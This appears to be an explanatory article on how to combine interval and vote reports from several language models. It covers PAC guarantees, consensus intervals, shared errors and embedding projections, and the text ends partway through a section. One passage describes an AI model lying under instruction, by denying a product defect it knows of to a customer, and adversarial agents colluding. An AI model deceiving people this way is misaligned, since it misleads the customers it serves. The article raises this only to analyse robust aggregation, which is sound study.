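# Consensus among fallible agents: probably-approximately-correct guarantees for combining the outputs of language models

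## The problem of combining fallible reports

Consensus among fallible agents is the problem of combining reports from several sources, any of which may be wrong, into one answer. Here, an agent is a large language model or a single run of one, since the same model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Each agent reports a yes or no, a choice among options, a number, or an interval meant to contain an unknown number. Voting theory, statistical learning theory and distributed computing all have theorems about combining such reports, but the theorems rest on different assumptions and give different guarantees.

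Suppose that five agents estimate one unknown quantity and report the intervals [10, 20], [12, 22], [14, 24], [13, 21] and [40, 50]. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives [17.8, 27.4], which is a poor summary of the reports. The first four intervals all contain the range from 14 to 20, but the average leaves out more than half of it. The average also includes the numbers between 24 and 27.4, which are in none of the reported intervals. Without the fifth agent, the average would have been [12.25, 21.75]. Each agent has a fifth of the weight, so an agent that raises its interval by 100 raises the average by 20, and there is no limit to how far a single agent can move it.

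The width of the averaged interval is also misleading because it doesn't reflect how much the agents disagree. It always equals the average of the reported widths, here 9.6, no matter how far apart the intervals are.

Averaging is reasonable when errors fall on both sides of the truth. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, using 960 prompts in total, and found that pooling the estimates cut the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points.

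The individual intervals in such a pool may also be unreliable. An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value, which should be 90% for a 90% interval. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions. None reached 90% coverage, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used rough-estimate puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³), and the 99% intervals of several small models contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage was lower still in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where eleven models gave 95% intervals for population statistics such as disease prevalence, and these contained the true value in only 9 to 44% of cases. The four reports above may well be too narrow, and their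 overlap does not correct this.

### Three meanings of consensus

Whether [17.8, 27.4] is a bad answer depends on what the answer is for. "Consensus" can mean what all the agents find acceptable. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and looks for the range of opinions that a group most approves. Consensus can also mean the truth, on which competent agents should converge. Condorcet's jury theorem, on when a majority is likely to be right, concerns this meaning. In distributed computing, consensus means one output that every honest agent holds. Protocols for Byzantine agreement aim at this when some participants lie and there is no trusted collector, a program that receives every report and computes the result honestly.

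Any of these can occur without the other two. Suppose the agents estimate how many days a repair will take, and it actually takes 30.

- Acceptable only: all five agents would accept any figure from 14 to 20. Each writes a different one in its own log, and every figure is wrong.
- True only: a program adopts the figure of the agent with the best past record, which is 30. The other agents reject 30 as absurd and keep their own figures in their logs.
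- Held in common only: messages go missing, and the protocol instructs every agent to record 0 when that happens. All the honest logs now match, on a false figure that no agent would have accepted.

A theorem about one kind of consensus therefore applies to another only with an extra assumption. For instance, wide approval is evidence of truth only if the agents are more likely to approve true statements than false ones and do not all err on the same statements.

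### What "probably approximately correct" promises

The usual form of guarantee about learning from a sample goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). The version below follows the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). Each point on a line represents an issue, meaning a statement or value that agents approve or reject. A learner sees m issues, each labeled "approved" or "rejected", and must predict the labels of issues it has not seen.

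The learner needs the sampled issues to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every issue is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Ten paraphrases of one statement are not independent, and last year's issues come from a different distribution than this year's if the topics have changed.

Before looking at the data, the learner also fixes a hypothesis class, the set of answers it can give. Here the class is all intervals on the line, and an interval predicts approval for points inside it and rejection for points outside. An interval's true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh issue. The learner cannot compute this, because it does not know how often each issue turns up, but it can count mistakes in the sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a hypothesis that makes the fewest. If the issues at 3, 4 and 6 are labelled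 "approved" and those at 1 and 9 "rejected", the interval [3, 6] makes no mistakes and ERM may return it. If the label at 4 changes to "rejected", every interval makes at least one mistake, and ERM returns an interval that makes exactly one.

A class is PAC learnable, for "probably approximately correct", if some algorithm and some sample-size function m(ε, δ) meet the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution of labelled issues, the algorithm receives at least m(ε, δ) independent examples and returns a hypothesis h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

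true error of h ≤ (lowest true error of any hypothesis in the class) + ε.

"Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty and a visitor who happens to taste only bad ones. A larger sample makes such a draw rarer, but no method of reasoning protects against it. "Approximately" refers to ε, the shortfall that remains even when the sample is representative, because a finite sample misses fine detail such as the exact place where approval stops.

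This is the agnostic form of the definition. The older form assumes that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, which is a strong assumption for language models. The agnostic form drops that assumption and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. If the agents approve two separate stretches of the line, no interval fits well, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still fit poorly. The guarantee also measures error against the labels the agents give, so if every agent approves a falsehood, a learner that predicts their approval counts as correct.

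### How large a sample

To see where m(ε, δ) comes from, begin with a single interval that the learner fixes in advance. Its error rate in the sample is an average of m numbers, each 0 or 1. The law of large numbers guarantees that this average approaches the true error as m grows, but gives no rate. Hoeffding's inequality does. If θ₁, …, θₘ are i.i.d. with mean μ, and all lie between a and b, then for every ε > 0

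P( |(θ₁ + … + θₘ)/m − μ| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mε² / (b − a)² ).

Suppose the learner wants the sample error to lie within 0.05 of the true error with probability 95%. Then ε = δ = 0.05 and b − a = 1, and the right-hand side falls to 0.05 once m ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689/0.005, or 738 issues. The required number grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Dividing δ by ten raises it to 1,199, while halving ε raises it to 2,952. The range matters as much as ε, since a range ten times as wide requires a hundred times as many issues.

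However, ERM searches through many intervals instead of fixing one in advance, and one of them may have a low sample error by luck. Sample error must therefore be close to true error for all of them at once, a property called uniform convergence. For a finite class, we can bound the chance that this fails by adding up the failure probabilities of the individual intervals. There are 1,326 intervals with whole-number ends between 0 and 50, so the bound gives ln(2 × 1,326/0.05)/0.005, or 2,176 issues. Every interval's sample error is then within 0.05 of its true error. The interval that ERM picks may still be 0.1 worse than the best one, because the sample can understate the error of the chosen interval by 0.05 and overstate the error of the best one by as much. Reducing that gap to 0.05 takes 8,704 issues.

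If the endpoints can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many intervals, and the sum is useless. The solution is to count the different ways the class can label a given sample. A class shatters a set of points if it can pick out every subset of them, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Intervals shatter the points 1 and 2: one interval contains both, another contains neither, and two more contain one each. Intervals cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two must contain the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The fraction of subsets that intervals can pick out shrinks quickly as the sample grows. For twenty points, they can pick out only 211 of the 1,048,576 subsets.

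For yes-or-no labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and agnostic learning then needs a sample size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The class of single intervals meets this condition, but the class of all finite unions of intervals does not, because it shatters every finite set of points. Some member of that larger class fits any sample perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next issue.

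### Random error, shared error and lying

All these sample sizes are numbers of issues, not agents. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the agents as well would mean treating a thousand reports on one question as a thousand independent draws around the truth. Whether that is justified depends on why the agents err.

A random error is a mistake that one run makes by chance. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, on a setting that should make it always choose the most probable continuation. They got 80 different texts. All the runs agreed up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 wrote "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". The runs differed because the load on the server varied, which changed how it grouped requests and therefore how it rounded its arithmetic.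 Both phrases are true, but if the rarer one had been false, it would have been a random error, and a vote among the runs would have removed it.

Repetition does not correct an error that the agents share. For example, two models may both accept the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, both accept 5%, ten times as many, though neither model is less accurate than before.

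Real models' errors overlap a good deal. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models does not solve the problem. A single model's agreement with itself does not show that it is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each trial. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones, because more samples from one model only give a better estimate of what that model tends to say.

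Lying differs from both in that the false report serves a purpose. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applies the word only to a model that knows the true answer and has an instruction or an incentive to give another. In one of its examples, a model is told to act as a salesperson and sell a product at any cost. The model lies if it denies a defect to the customer that it can name when asked plainly. The motive is irrelevant to a proof, but the liar's ability to choose the most damaging report is not. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a weak adversary, which flips labels at random, with a strong one, which knows all the data and the learning algorithm before it acts. For the purpose of guarantees, an adversarial agent is the strong kind, and it may report anything and collude with others. Theorems then limit only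 the number of such agents, f out of n.

The fifth agent may have reported [40, 50] by a one-off mistake, in which case a second run would probably give an interval near the other four. It may also be lying to pull the average upward. Or it may be the only agent that is right, while the other four repeat the same misconception, in which case a rule that discards outliers would discard the best report. The five intervals alone don't show which explanation is correct, so any guarantee about the combined answer must rest on an assumption about how the agents err.

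## Learning an agreed interval from approvals

Blair and colleagues treat each report as a truthful statement of what an agent accepts, without asking why agents err, and look for the interval with the most support. They had people in mind, particularly users of Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements on a policy question and vote on one another's. The same mathematics applies to language models that report intervals, but the result is still a range that the agents accept on balance, whether or not it contains the true value.

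### Net agreement

Every issue in the model is a point x on a line. (Written statements must first become numbers, which raises problems of its own.) Each of n agents approves the points inside one interval and rejects all others. If k agents approve x, the net agreement at x is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals:

l(x) = k − (n − k) = 2k − n.

The five reports from the previous section are [10, 20], [12, 22], [14, 24], [13, 21] and [40, 50]. The point 17 lies in four of them, so l(17) = 3. The point 11 lies in only one, so l(11) = −3.

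Issues come from a distribution P, which describes how often each position turns up in the discussion. Blair and colleagues include it because some agreement is worth little. All participants in a debate about AI might approve the statement that most past progress happened in universities, but hardly anyone is arguing about that. Whether companies should publish their models comes up far more often, and agreement there would mean more. The score of an interval I therefore weights net agreement by how often issues occur:

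Φ(I) = E[ l(x) · 1{x ∈ I} ], with x drawn from P.

The factor 1{x ∈ I} equals 1 if x is in I and 0 otherwise, so only issues inside the interval count. The consensus interval is the one with the highest Φ.

This score also measures how well an interval predicts votes, which connects it to the PAC definition. Suppose we draw an agent and an issue at random, and predict that the agent approves the issue if it lies inside the interval I and rejects it otherwise. The probability that this prediction is wrong equals a constant minus Φ(I)/n. The consensus interval therefore predicts votes best, and an interval whose Φ is 0.1n below the maximum is wrong with probability 10 percentage points higher.

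For the five reports, net agreement is positive exactly on [13, 21], so this is the consensus interval for any P. Unlike the average, the interval stays the same if the fifth agent reports [1040, 1050] instead of [40, 50], because that agent contributes −1 at every point between 13 and 21 in either case.

When most agents approve two separate stretches of the line but reject the gap between them, the consensus interval may still include the gap, depending on P. Suppose three agents report [0, 20], [0, 10] and [14, 20]. Net agreement is 1 from 0 to 10, −1 between 10 and 14, and 1 from 14 to 20. If issues are spread evenly from 0 to 20, [0, 10] scores 0.5 and the whole range scores 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the consensus interval is [0, 20], even though two of the three agents reject everything between 10 and 14. If instead half of all issues fall in that gap, with 30% below it and 20% above,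 the whole range scores 0 and the consensus interval is [0, 10], with a score of 0.3.

### Majorities and minorities

The consensus interval can also leave out everything a large minority approves. Suppose 60 agents approve [0, 4], 40 approve [6, 10], and issues are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The consensus interval is [0, 4], and none of the 40 approves any point in it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition, based on the proportional veto core from voting theory, that gives every group influence in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 40% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. In general, a group with a share s of the voters can block a statement if the alternatives that all its members prefer to it have a total probability above 1 − s. The core consists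 of the statements that no group can block.

In the example, let the 60 rank statements by closeness to 2 and the 40 by closeness to 8. The 40 can block any point below 4 because they prefer everything above it, and that is more than 60% of the line. The 60 can block any point above 4 in the same way. This leaves only 4, the edge of the majority's range closest to the minority.

A core of one point is hard to find by sampling, so Chooi and colleagues add a tolerance ε. A group can now rule out a point only if the alternatives it prefers have probability above 1 − s + ε. With ε = 0.1, every point from 3 to 5 survives. They prove that the surviving set always has probability at least ε, and that an algorithm can find a surviving point using a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/ε². They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In tests with statements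 and preferences that ChatGPT generated for different personas, standard voting rules such as plurality sometimes chose statements far from the core.

Their method needs comparisons between statements, not only approvals as in Blair and colleagues' method, and is less clearly suited to questions of fact. If 40 of 100 agents give a different estimate, the proportional veto core moves the answer toward that estimate, whether or not it is right.

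### Finding the best interval in a sample

P is unknown, but the learner has m issues drawn independently from it. The learner estimates Φ(I) by summing the net agreement of the sampled issues inside I and dividing by m. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the interval with the largest sum.

There are infinitely many intervals, but most of them are interchangeable. Suppose the sampled issues are 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 and 45. The intervals [12.5, 22.9] and [13, 21] contain the same five issues and so have the same sum. Any interval that contains an issue can shrink until its ends touch the outermost issues inside it, without changing its sum. Some best interval therefore starts and ends at a sampled issue, possibly the same one, which leaves 36 candidates here. With 100,000 issues there would be about five billion.

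Once the issues are in order, the task is to find the run of consecutive scores with the largest sum. This is the maximum-subarray problem. *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem* (Kadane, 2023) traces it to Ulf Grenander's work on two-dimensional array data at Brown University. Checking every run from scratch takes time proportional to m³. Grenander had reduced this to m², and Michael Shamos to m log m. When Shamos presented the problem at a seminar in the late 1970s, the statistician Joseph Kadane suggested a method that reads the list only once.

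A best run never begins with a stretch whose sum is negative, because dropping that stretch would raise the total. The algorithm therefore keeps a running sum, resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero, and records the highest sum so far and where that run began and ended. For the five reports, it proceeds as follows.

| Issue | Approvals | Net agreement | Running sum | Best run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
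| 11 | 1 | −3 | −3, then reset to 0 | [11, 11] |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | [13, 13] |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 4 | [13, 15] |
| 17 | 4 | 3 | 7 | [13, 17] |
| 19 | 4 | 3 | 10 | [13, 19] |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 11 | [13, 21] |
| 23 | 1 | −3 | 8 | [13, 21] |
| 45 | 1 | −3 | 5 | [13, 21] |

The result is [13, 21], whose net votes sum to 11, or 1.375 per sampled issue. The averaged interval, [17.8, 27.4], contains only the sampled issues 19, 21 and 23, whose net votes sum to 1. When used to predict the 40 votes (five agents on eight issues), [13, 21] is wrong on 10 and the averaged interval is wrong on 20, the number expected from random guessing.

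The last step takes time proportional to m. Computing the scores takes longer, because checking each issue against each agent's interval takes nm steps and sorting the issues adds time proportional to m log m. For large panels, Blair and colleagues suggest sorting the issues and the agents' endpoints together and moving along the line from left to right. The count of approvals rises by one where an interval starts and falls by one after it ends, so a single pass gives every score, and the total time is proportional to (n + m) log(n + m). Even with 100 agents and 100,000 issues, the simpler method needs only ten million comparisons, which a computer makes quickly, whereas getting ten million votes from the agents is expensive.

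If no sampled issue has positive net agreement, the algorithm returns a single point. Suppose five agents report [0, 1], [2, 3], [4, 5], [6, 7] and [8, 9], and the sampled issues are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Each issue has one approval and a score of −3. Adding a second issue to a run only lowers its sum, so the algorithm returns [0.5, 0.5], the first of three tied options. The agents agree on nothing, even though the answer looks precise. A single point can also be the right result when only one sampled issue has majority support. The sign of the score distinguishes these cases, so a program that uses this method should report the score with the interval.

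The better-known version of Kadane's algorithm, which Jon Bentley published, returns the empty set in this case. Kadane proves that the two versions can differ only when no score is positive. For a consensus interval, the empty set is arguably the more accurate output, though Kadane slightly prefers returning the largest entry because that gives more information.

### How many issues the theorem requires

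The interval with the highest score in the sample may not have the highest Φ, so the learner again needs uniform convergence. The VC dimension applies only to yes-or-no labels, but here each interval I corresponds to a function that equals l(x) inside I and 0 outside, with values from −n to n.

The pseudo-dimension extends the idea to such functions. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) uses a definition in which each point has its own fixed threshold. A function labels a point "above" if its value there exceeds the threshold, and "below" otherwise. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every pattern of labels.

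Consider the issues 15 and 23, where net agreement is 3 and −3, and set the thresholds at 1.5 and −1.5. The function for I is above the threshold at 15 exactly when I contains 15, because its value is then 3 rather than 0. At 23 it is above the threshold exactly when I does not contain 23, because its value is then 0 rather than −3. The four possible patterns all occur:

- [15, 15] gives above at 15 and above at 23.
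- [15, 23] gives above at 15 and below at 23.
- [23, 23] gives below at 15 and below at 23.
- [30, 30] gives below at 15 and above at 23.

The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 2. It is also at most 2, however many agents there are, because the label at each point depends only on whether the interval I contains it, and intervals cannot shatter three points.

A general result, which *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) uses in a study of prices, then gives the form of the bound. For functions with values between 0 and H and pseudo-dimension d, a sufficient sample size grows as (H/ε)² (d ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)). Blair and colleagues work out the constants for their case. If

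m ≥ (32n²/ε²) · ( 2 ln(32en/ε) + ln(12e) + ln(1/δ) ),

where e ≈ 2.718, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample score of every interval is within ε of its true score.

The proof replaces the infinitely many functions in the class with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every function is within ε/8 of one of them on average over a sample of 2m points. 3e(32en/ε)² representatives are enough. For each one, the chance of a misleading sample shrinks in proportion to exp(−mε²/(32n²)). The overall chance of failure is at most 4 times the product of these two quantities, and requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

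In this theorem ε counts net votes, so its meaning depends on the number of agents. An error of one net vote is large for a panel of five and small for a panel of 1,000. To allow an error of 0.1 per agent, set ε = 0.1n. Then n/ε = 10 for a panel of any size, and with δ = 0.05 the formula becomes

m ≥ 3,200 · (13.54 + 3.48 + 3.00) ≈ 64,000 issues.

A larger panel therefore needs no more issues for the same accuracy per agent, though it does not need fewer either.

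As with yes-or-no labels, the interval that the algorithm returns may score lower than the best one by up to twice the sampling error, here 2ε. With 64,000 issues, this loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 per agent. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 274,000 issues. Even then, a useless interval can satisfy the guarantee, because Φ(I)/n is never larger than the probability that an issue falls in I. If only one issue in ten falls where the agents agree, the best score is at most 0.1 per agent, so an interval where no issues occur, which scores 0, satisfies the guarantee.

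These sample sizes are larger than necessary, at least when the learner knows every agent's interval. It then knows l(x) everywhere and has to learn only P. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2mt²), the share of sampled issues at or below x is within t of the true probability for all x at once. The probability of an interval is the difference between two such values, so its error is at most 2t. An agent's contribution to Φ(I) is twice the probability of the overlap between I and the agent's own interval, minus the probability of I, so the error per agent is at most 4t + 2t = 6t. Setting 6t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives 6,640 issues, about a tenth of what the theorem requires for the same accuracy.

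Both calculations concern only the sampling of issues. If chance flips some votes or some voters lie, the guarantee holds only for the votes actually cast. The method would also return [13, 21] with the same guarantee if the true value of the quantity the five agents are estimating were 45.

### The simulations

Blair and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, with no real votes and no language models. Each trial simulated 100 voters, each approving an interval on a line from 0 to 1. The interval had a random centre and a random width from a set range, and any part that extended past one end of the line wrapped around to the other. The experiments used four ranges of widths and three distributions of issues: uniform, a normal distribution concentrated around the middle, and an exponential distribution with most issues near 0. They ran 100 trials for each combination. They left out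 very narrow approvals because then usually no point has majority support and the best region shrinks to a single point.

The target was ε = δ = 0.01. This is very strict for 100 voters, since one voter who changes sides on one issue in 200 alters the score by 0.01. The theorem would require about 1.1 × 10¹¹ issues, and the shorter argument above would require about 10¹⁰. The largest sample in the experiments had about 138,000 issues, roughly 820,000 times fewer than the theorem requires. In most settings, samples of this size or smaller were enough to find a region within 0.01 of the best score.

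One reason is that the theorem requires an accurate score for every interval, whereas the algorithm only has to pick a good one. In these experiments it has the exact net agreement at every sampled issue. Where net agreement changes from positive to negative, the algorithm can misplace the boundary by at most the distance between neighbouring issues, and net agreement is close to zero there, so the error lowers the score only slightly. With 10,000 evenly spread issues and a net agreement of −2 just past the boundary, including one extra gap between issues lowers the score by about 0.0002 net votes. It is harder to decide whether to join two approved stretches across a rejected one, which depends on how many issues fall in each stretch.

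However, 100 trials are too few to confirm a failure rate as low as 1%, because even if all of them succeed, the true rate could plausibly be almost 3%. The results make it very likely that the bound is looser than necessary for data of this kind, but they do not show that a smaller number would be safe for every distribution.

A second experiment kept 10,000 issues but asked only some of the voters, and the quality of the result fell quickly. If half of the 100 voters approve an issue, its net agreement is zero, but an estimate from 50 randomly chosen voters will typically be off by about 10 net votes, a thousand times the target error. Adding issues does not help if the same 50 voters answer them all, because the result then describes those 50 rather than the whole panel.

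Blair and colleagues simulated voters with independent intervals, so they suspect that quality would fall more slowly if voters resembled one another. Language models do resemble one another, so a few might represent a large panel quite well.

### Asking each agent fewer questions

In the third experiment, every voter answered questions, but the questions were chosen adaptively. A voter who approves a single interval does not have to vote on every issue, because the two ends of the interval determine all their votes.

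The search first looks for any issue that the voter approves, starting with the middle issue in the sorted list, then the ones a quarter and three quarters of the way along, then the eighths, and so on. Once it finds one, it locates each end of the interval by binary search, which halves the remaining list with every answer. For example, the agent that reports [10, 20] approves 17, the fourth of the eight issues above. To the left, the agent approves 13 and then 11, the first issue in the list. To the right, it rejects 21 and approves 19. These five answers determine its votes on all eight issues.

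With 100,000 issues and approval widths between 0.4 and 0.6, voters answered slightly more than 30 questions on average. This is about the expected number, because an interval that covers at least 0.4 of an evenly filled line must contain one of the first three issues searched, and finding each end among 50,000 issues takes about 16 answers. For 100 voters, the total falls from ten million votes to a little over 3,000.

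Narrower intervals take more questions because the first stage, finding an approved issue, takes longer. The agent that reports [40, 50] rejects the first seven issues before it approves 45, so the search asks about eight. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) analyses a similar method that looks for the first approved point by asking about random issues. If an agent approves a fraction w of issues, then asking about (1/w) ln(1/δ) random issues finds an approved one with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that is 6 questions when the agent approves half of all issues and 300 when it approves 1%. The binary searches add only a logarithmic number of questions, so for narrow intervals almost all the questions are spent finding the first approved issue.

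Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, study elections in which each voter approves an interval of candidates. They prove that the average number of questions can stay logarithmic in the number of candidates, m, even when some voters have narrow intervals. In the simplest case of their model, the two ends of a voter's interval are independent draws from the same distribution. Narrow intervals are then uncommon. If the line is rescaled so that the draws are uniform, only about 2% of voters approve less than 1% of it. The search checks finer and finer points, and the chance that it has still found no approved candidate halves with each round. If it has found none after about log₂ m rounds, it checks every candidate. This takes m questions but happens with probability at most 1/m, so it adds only about one question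 to the average.

The method also involves asking the voter whether everything they approve lies between two given positions. A single "yes" for the positions of two neighbouring candidates shows that the voter approves no one. Language models can easily answer such questions, but they can also state their intervals directly, as the five agents did. A search is therefore useful only if the models judge individual values more reliably than they state bounds.

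Adaptive questioning also makes each answer more important. If the agent with the interval [10, 20] mistakenly rejects 13, the search sets the start of the agent's approvals at 15 and never tests 11, so one wrong answer changes two votes. In a list of 100,000 issues, an early mistake can change tens of thousands of votes.

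## Turning free-text answers into points on a line

The consensus interval requires every statement to have a position on a line, and every agent to approve one unbroken stretch of that line. Agents that estimate a number easily meet both conditions, since an agent that accepts 14 and 20 will normally accept 17. Written opinions have no positions until a program computes them. Blair and colleagues take the positions as given and assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has a favourite point and likes statements less the farther they are from it. An agent that approves every statement it likes more than a certain amount therefore approves an interval. Their example is a scale of AI policy from "progress" to "precaution", which runs from unhindered development through industry self-regulation and government regulation to a permanent ban on systems beyond some level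 of capability.

### From sentences to coordinates

The first step is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. A typical embedding model splits a sentence into words and word fragments, gives each one a vector, and passes the vectors through a neural network that adjusts each one to reflect the words around it. Averaging the adjusted vectors gives one vector for the whole sentence, usually with several hundred numbers. The network is trained so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

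The second step reduces each vector to one number, usually by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector v̄ from every vector v and finds the unit vector u along which the statements are most spread out. A statement's coordinate is x = u · (v − v̄). This discards any difference at right angles to u, so two statements that differ only in that way get the same coordinate.

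Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much AI regulation a statement calls for, and the second measures whether it calls for companies to publish their models. Five agents vote on four statements, A to D. Three agents vote based only on publication, so they approve A and D. The other two approve all four.

| Statement | Vector | Coordinate | Approvals | Net agreement |
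|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new rules, publish models | (−3, 1) | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| B: voluntary rules, keep models private | (−1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C: mandatory audits, keep models private | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D: strict licensing, publish models | (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The statements vary more in regulation (variance 5) than in publication (variance 1), and the two are uncorrelated, so PCA keeps regulation and drops publication. Three agents now approve both ends of the line and reject the middle. The whole line totals 5 − 1 − 1 + 5 = 8 net votes, while either end alone has 5. The consensus interval therefore runs from A to D and includes two statements that three of the five agents reject.

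The line keeps 5/6 (83%) of the variance among the texts, but the votes depend entirely on the 17% that PCA dropped. Applying PCA to the votes instead, as Polis does, would help in this case. A and D received identical votes, so they would share one point. B and C would share another, and an interval could contain the first pair without the second. However, a new statement would have no position until agents had voted on it. The PAC guarantee also assumes a line fixed in advance, so the votes that determine the line should not be reused to find the interval.

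### How the mix of statements changes the result

Blair and colleagues call a position's frequency under P its salience. On a platform such as Polis, salience depends on which statements participants choose to write. The next table keeps the votes from the example and changes only the mix of statements.

| Share of A, B, C, D | Φ of whole line | Φ of A alone | Φ of D alone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
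| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | A to D |
| 15%, 40%, 40%, 5% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| 5%, 40%, 40%, 15% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | D |

In the second row, for example, the whole line scores 0.15 × 5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.2. The consensus moves from "no new rules" in the second row to "strict licensing" in the third, although no agent has changed its mind. (If PCA is run again on each new mix, the line tilts slightly, but the statements stay in the same order.)

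Weighting by frequency makes sense if people write more about what matters to them. But ten paraphrases of B count ten times, so a dishonest participant can increase B's weight by planting paraphrases. When a language model writes the statements, P depends on the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt influences the result.

### Keeping more than one dimension

In the example, keeping both coordinates would solve the problem. A box that allows any amount of regulation but requires publication contains only A and D. Blair and colleagues leave boxes and other shapes to future work, but their proof extends to boxes with little change. A box in k dimensions has VC dimension 2k, and the pseudo-dimension is no larger, for the same reason as with intervals. With an error of 0.1 per agent and δ = 0.05, the number of issues required rises from about 64,000 for one dimension to about 109,000 for two.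 For an embedding with 384 numbers, it is about 17 million, so reducing the number of dimensions is still useful. Computation also becomes slower. A simple method in two dimensions tries every pair of left and right sides and runs Kadane's algorithm between them, which takes time proportional to m³ instead of m.

Learning theory does not require answers to be points on a line. According to Blair and colleagues, Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) had already treated collective choice as a statistical learning problem. Qiu used the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, to bound the error of generalising from a sample. Qiu focused on the axioms that a choice rule should satisfy rather than on finding a best interval.

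Whether one dimension is enough depends on the group. The largest test comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to posts. X publishes a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and it identifies these raters by placing all raters and corrections on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the underlying model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines* (2026) and found two axes. They interpret the first as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions.

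Their main evidence is how well the model predicts ratings it was not trained on. On a later release of the data, with ratings from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Raters' positions on the second axis, learned without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, also improved predictions on both topics, and by more than the first axis did. The share of variance was useless as a test, because when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the second axis still accounted for half the variance but predicted nothing.

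Some notes with at least 100 ratings hardly divide left from right. Of these, X published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes have low overall helpfulness scores in the two-axis model too, so leaving out the second axis did not cause this gap. But a one-axis model cannot show that a particular group of raters supports these notes.

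Evidence is mixed on whether political positions fit on a single line. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), economic and social positions in three collections of chatbot conversations correlated at only 0.21 to 0.36, too weakly for a single left–right scale. A line worked much better for French news outlets in *FrIdéo* (2026), where six kinds of evidence about their ideology had pairwise correlations between 0.71 and 0.94. Polarisation may explain part of the difference, since *SimPol* (2026) cites research in which opinions had fewer dimensions in more polarised groups. A line may therefore fit best where there is the least agreement.

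A single language model can also violate the assumption. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options and found cycles that no single ranking explains, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. A model with such cycles has no single peak, and two runs of it may follow different rankings.

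### Deciding whether two texts agree

Even with enough dimensions, an embedding may put two statements close together even though agents would vote on them differently. "Some AI systems should need a licence" and "All AI systems should need a licence" share a topic and differ by only one word. If both land on the same point x and an agent approves only the first, then l(x) has no definite value.

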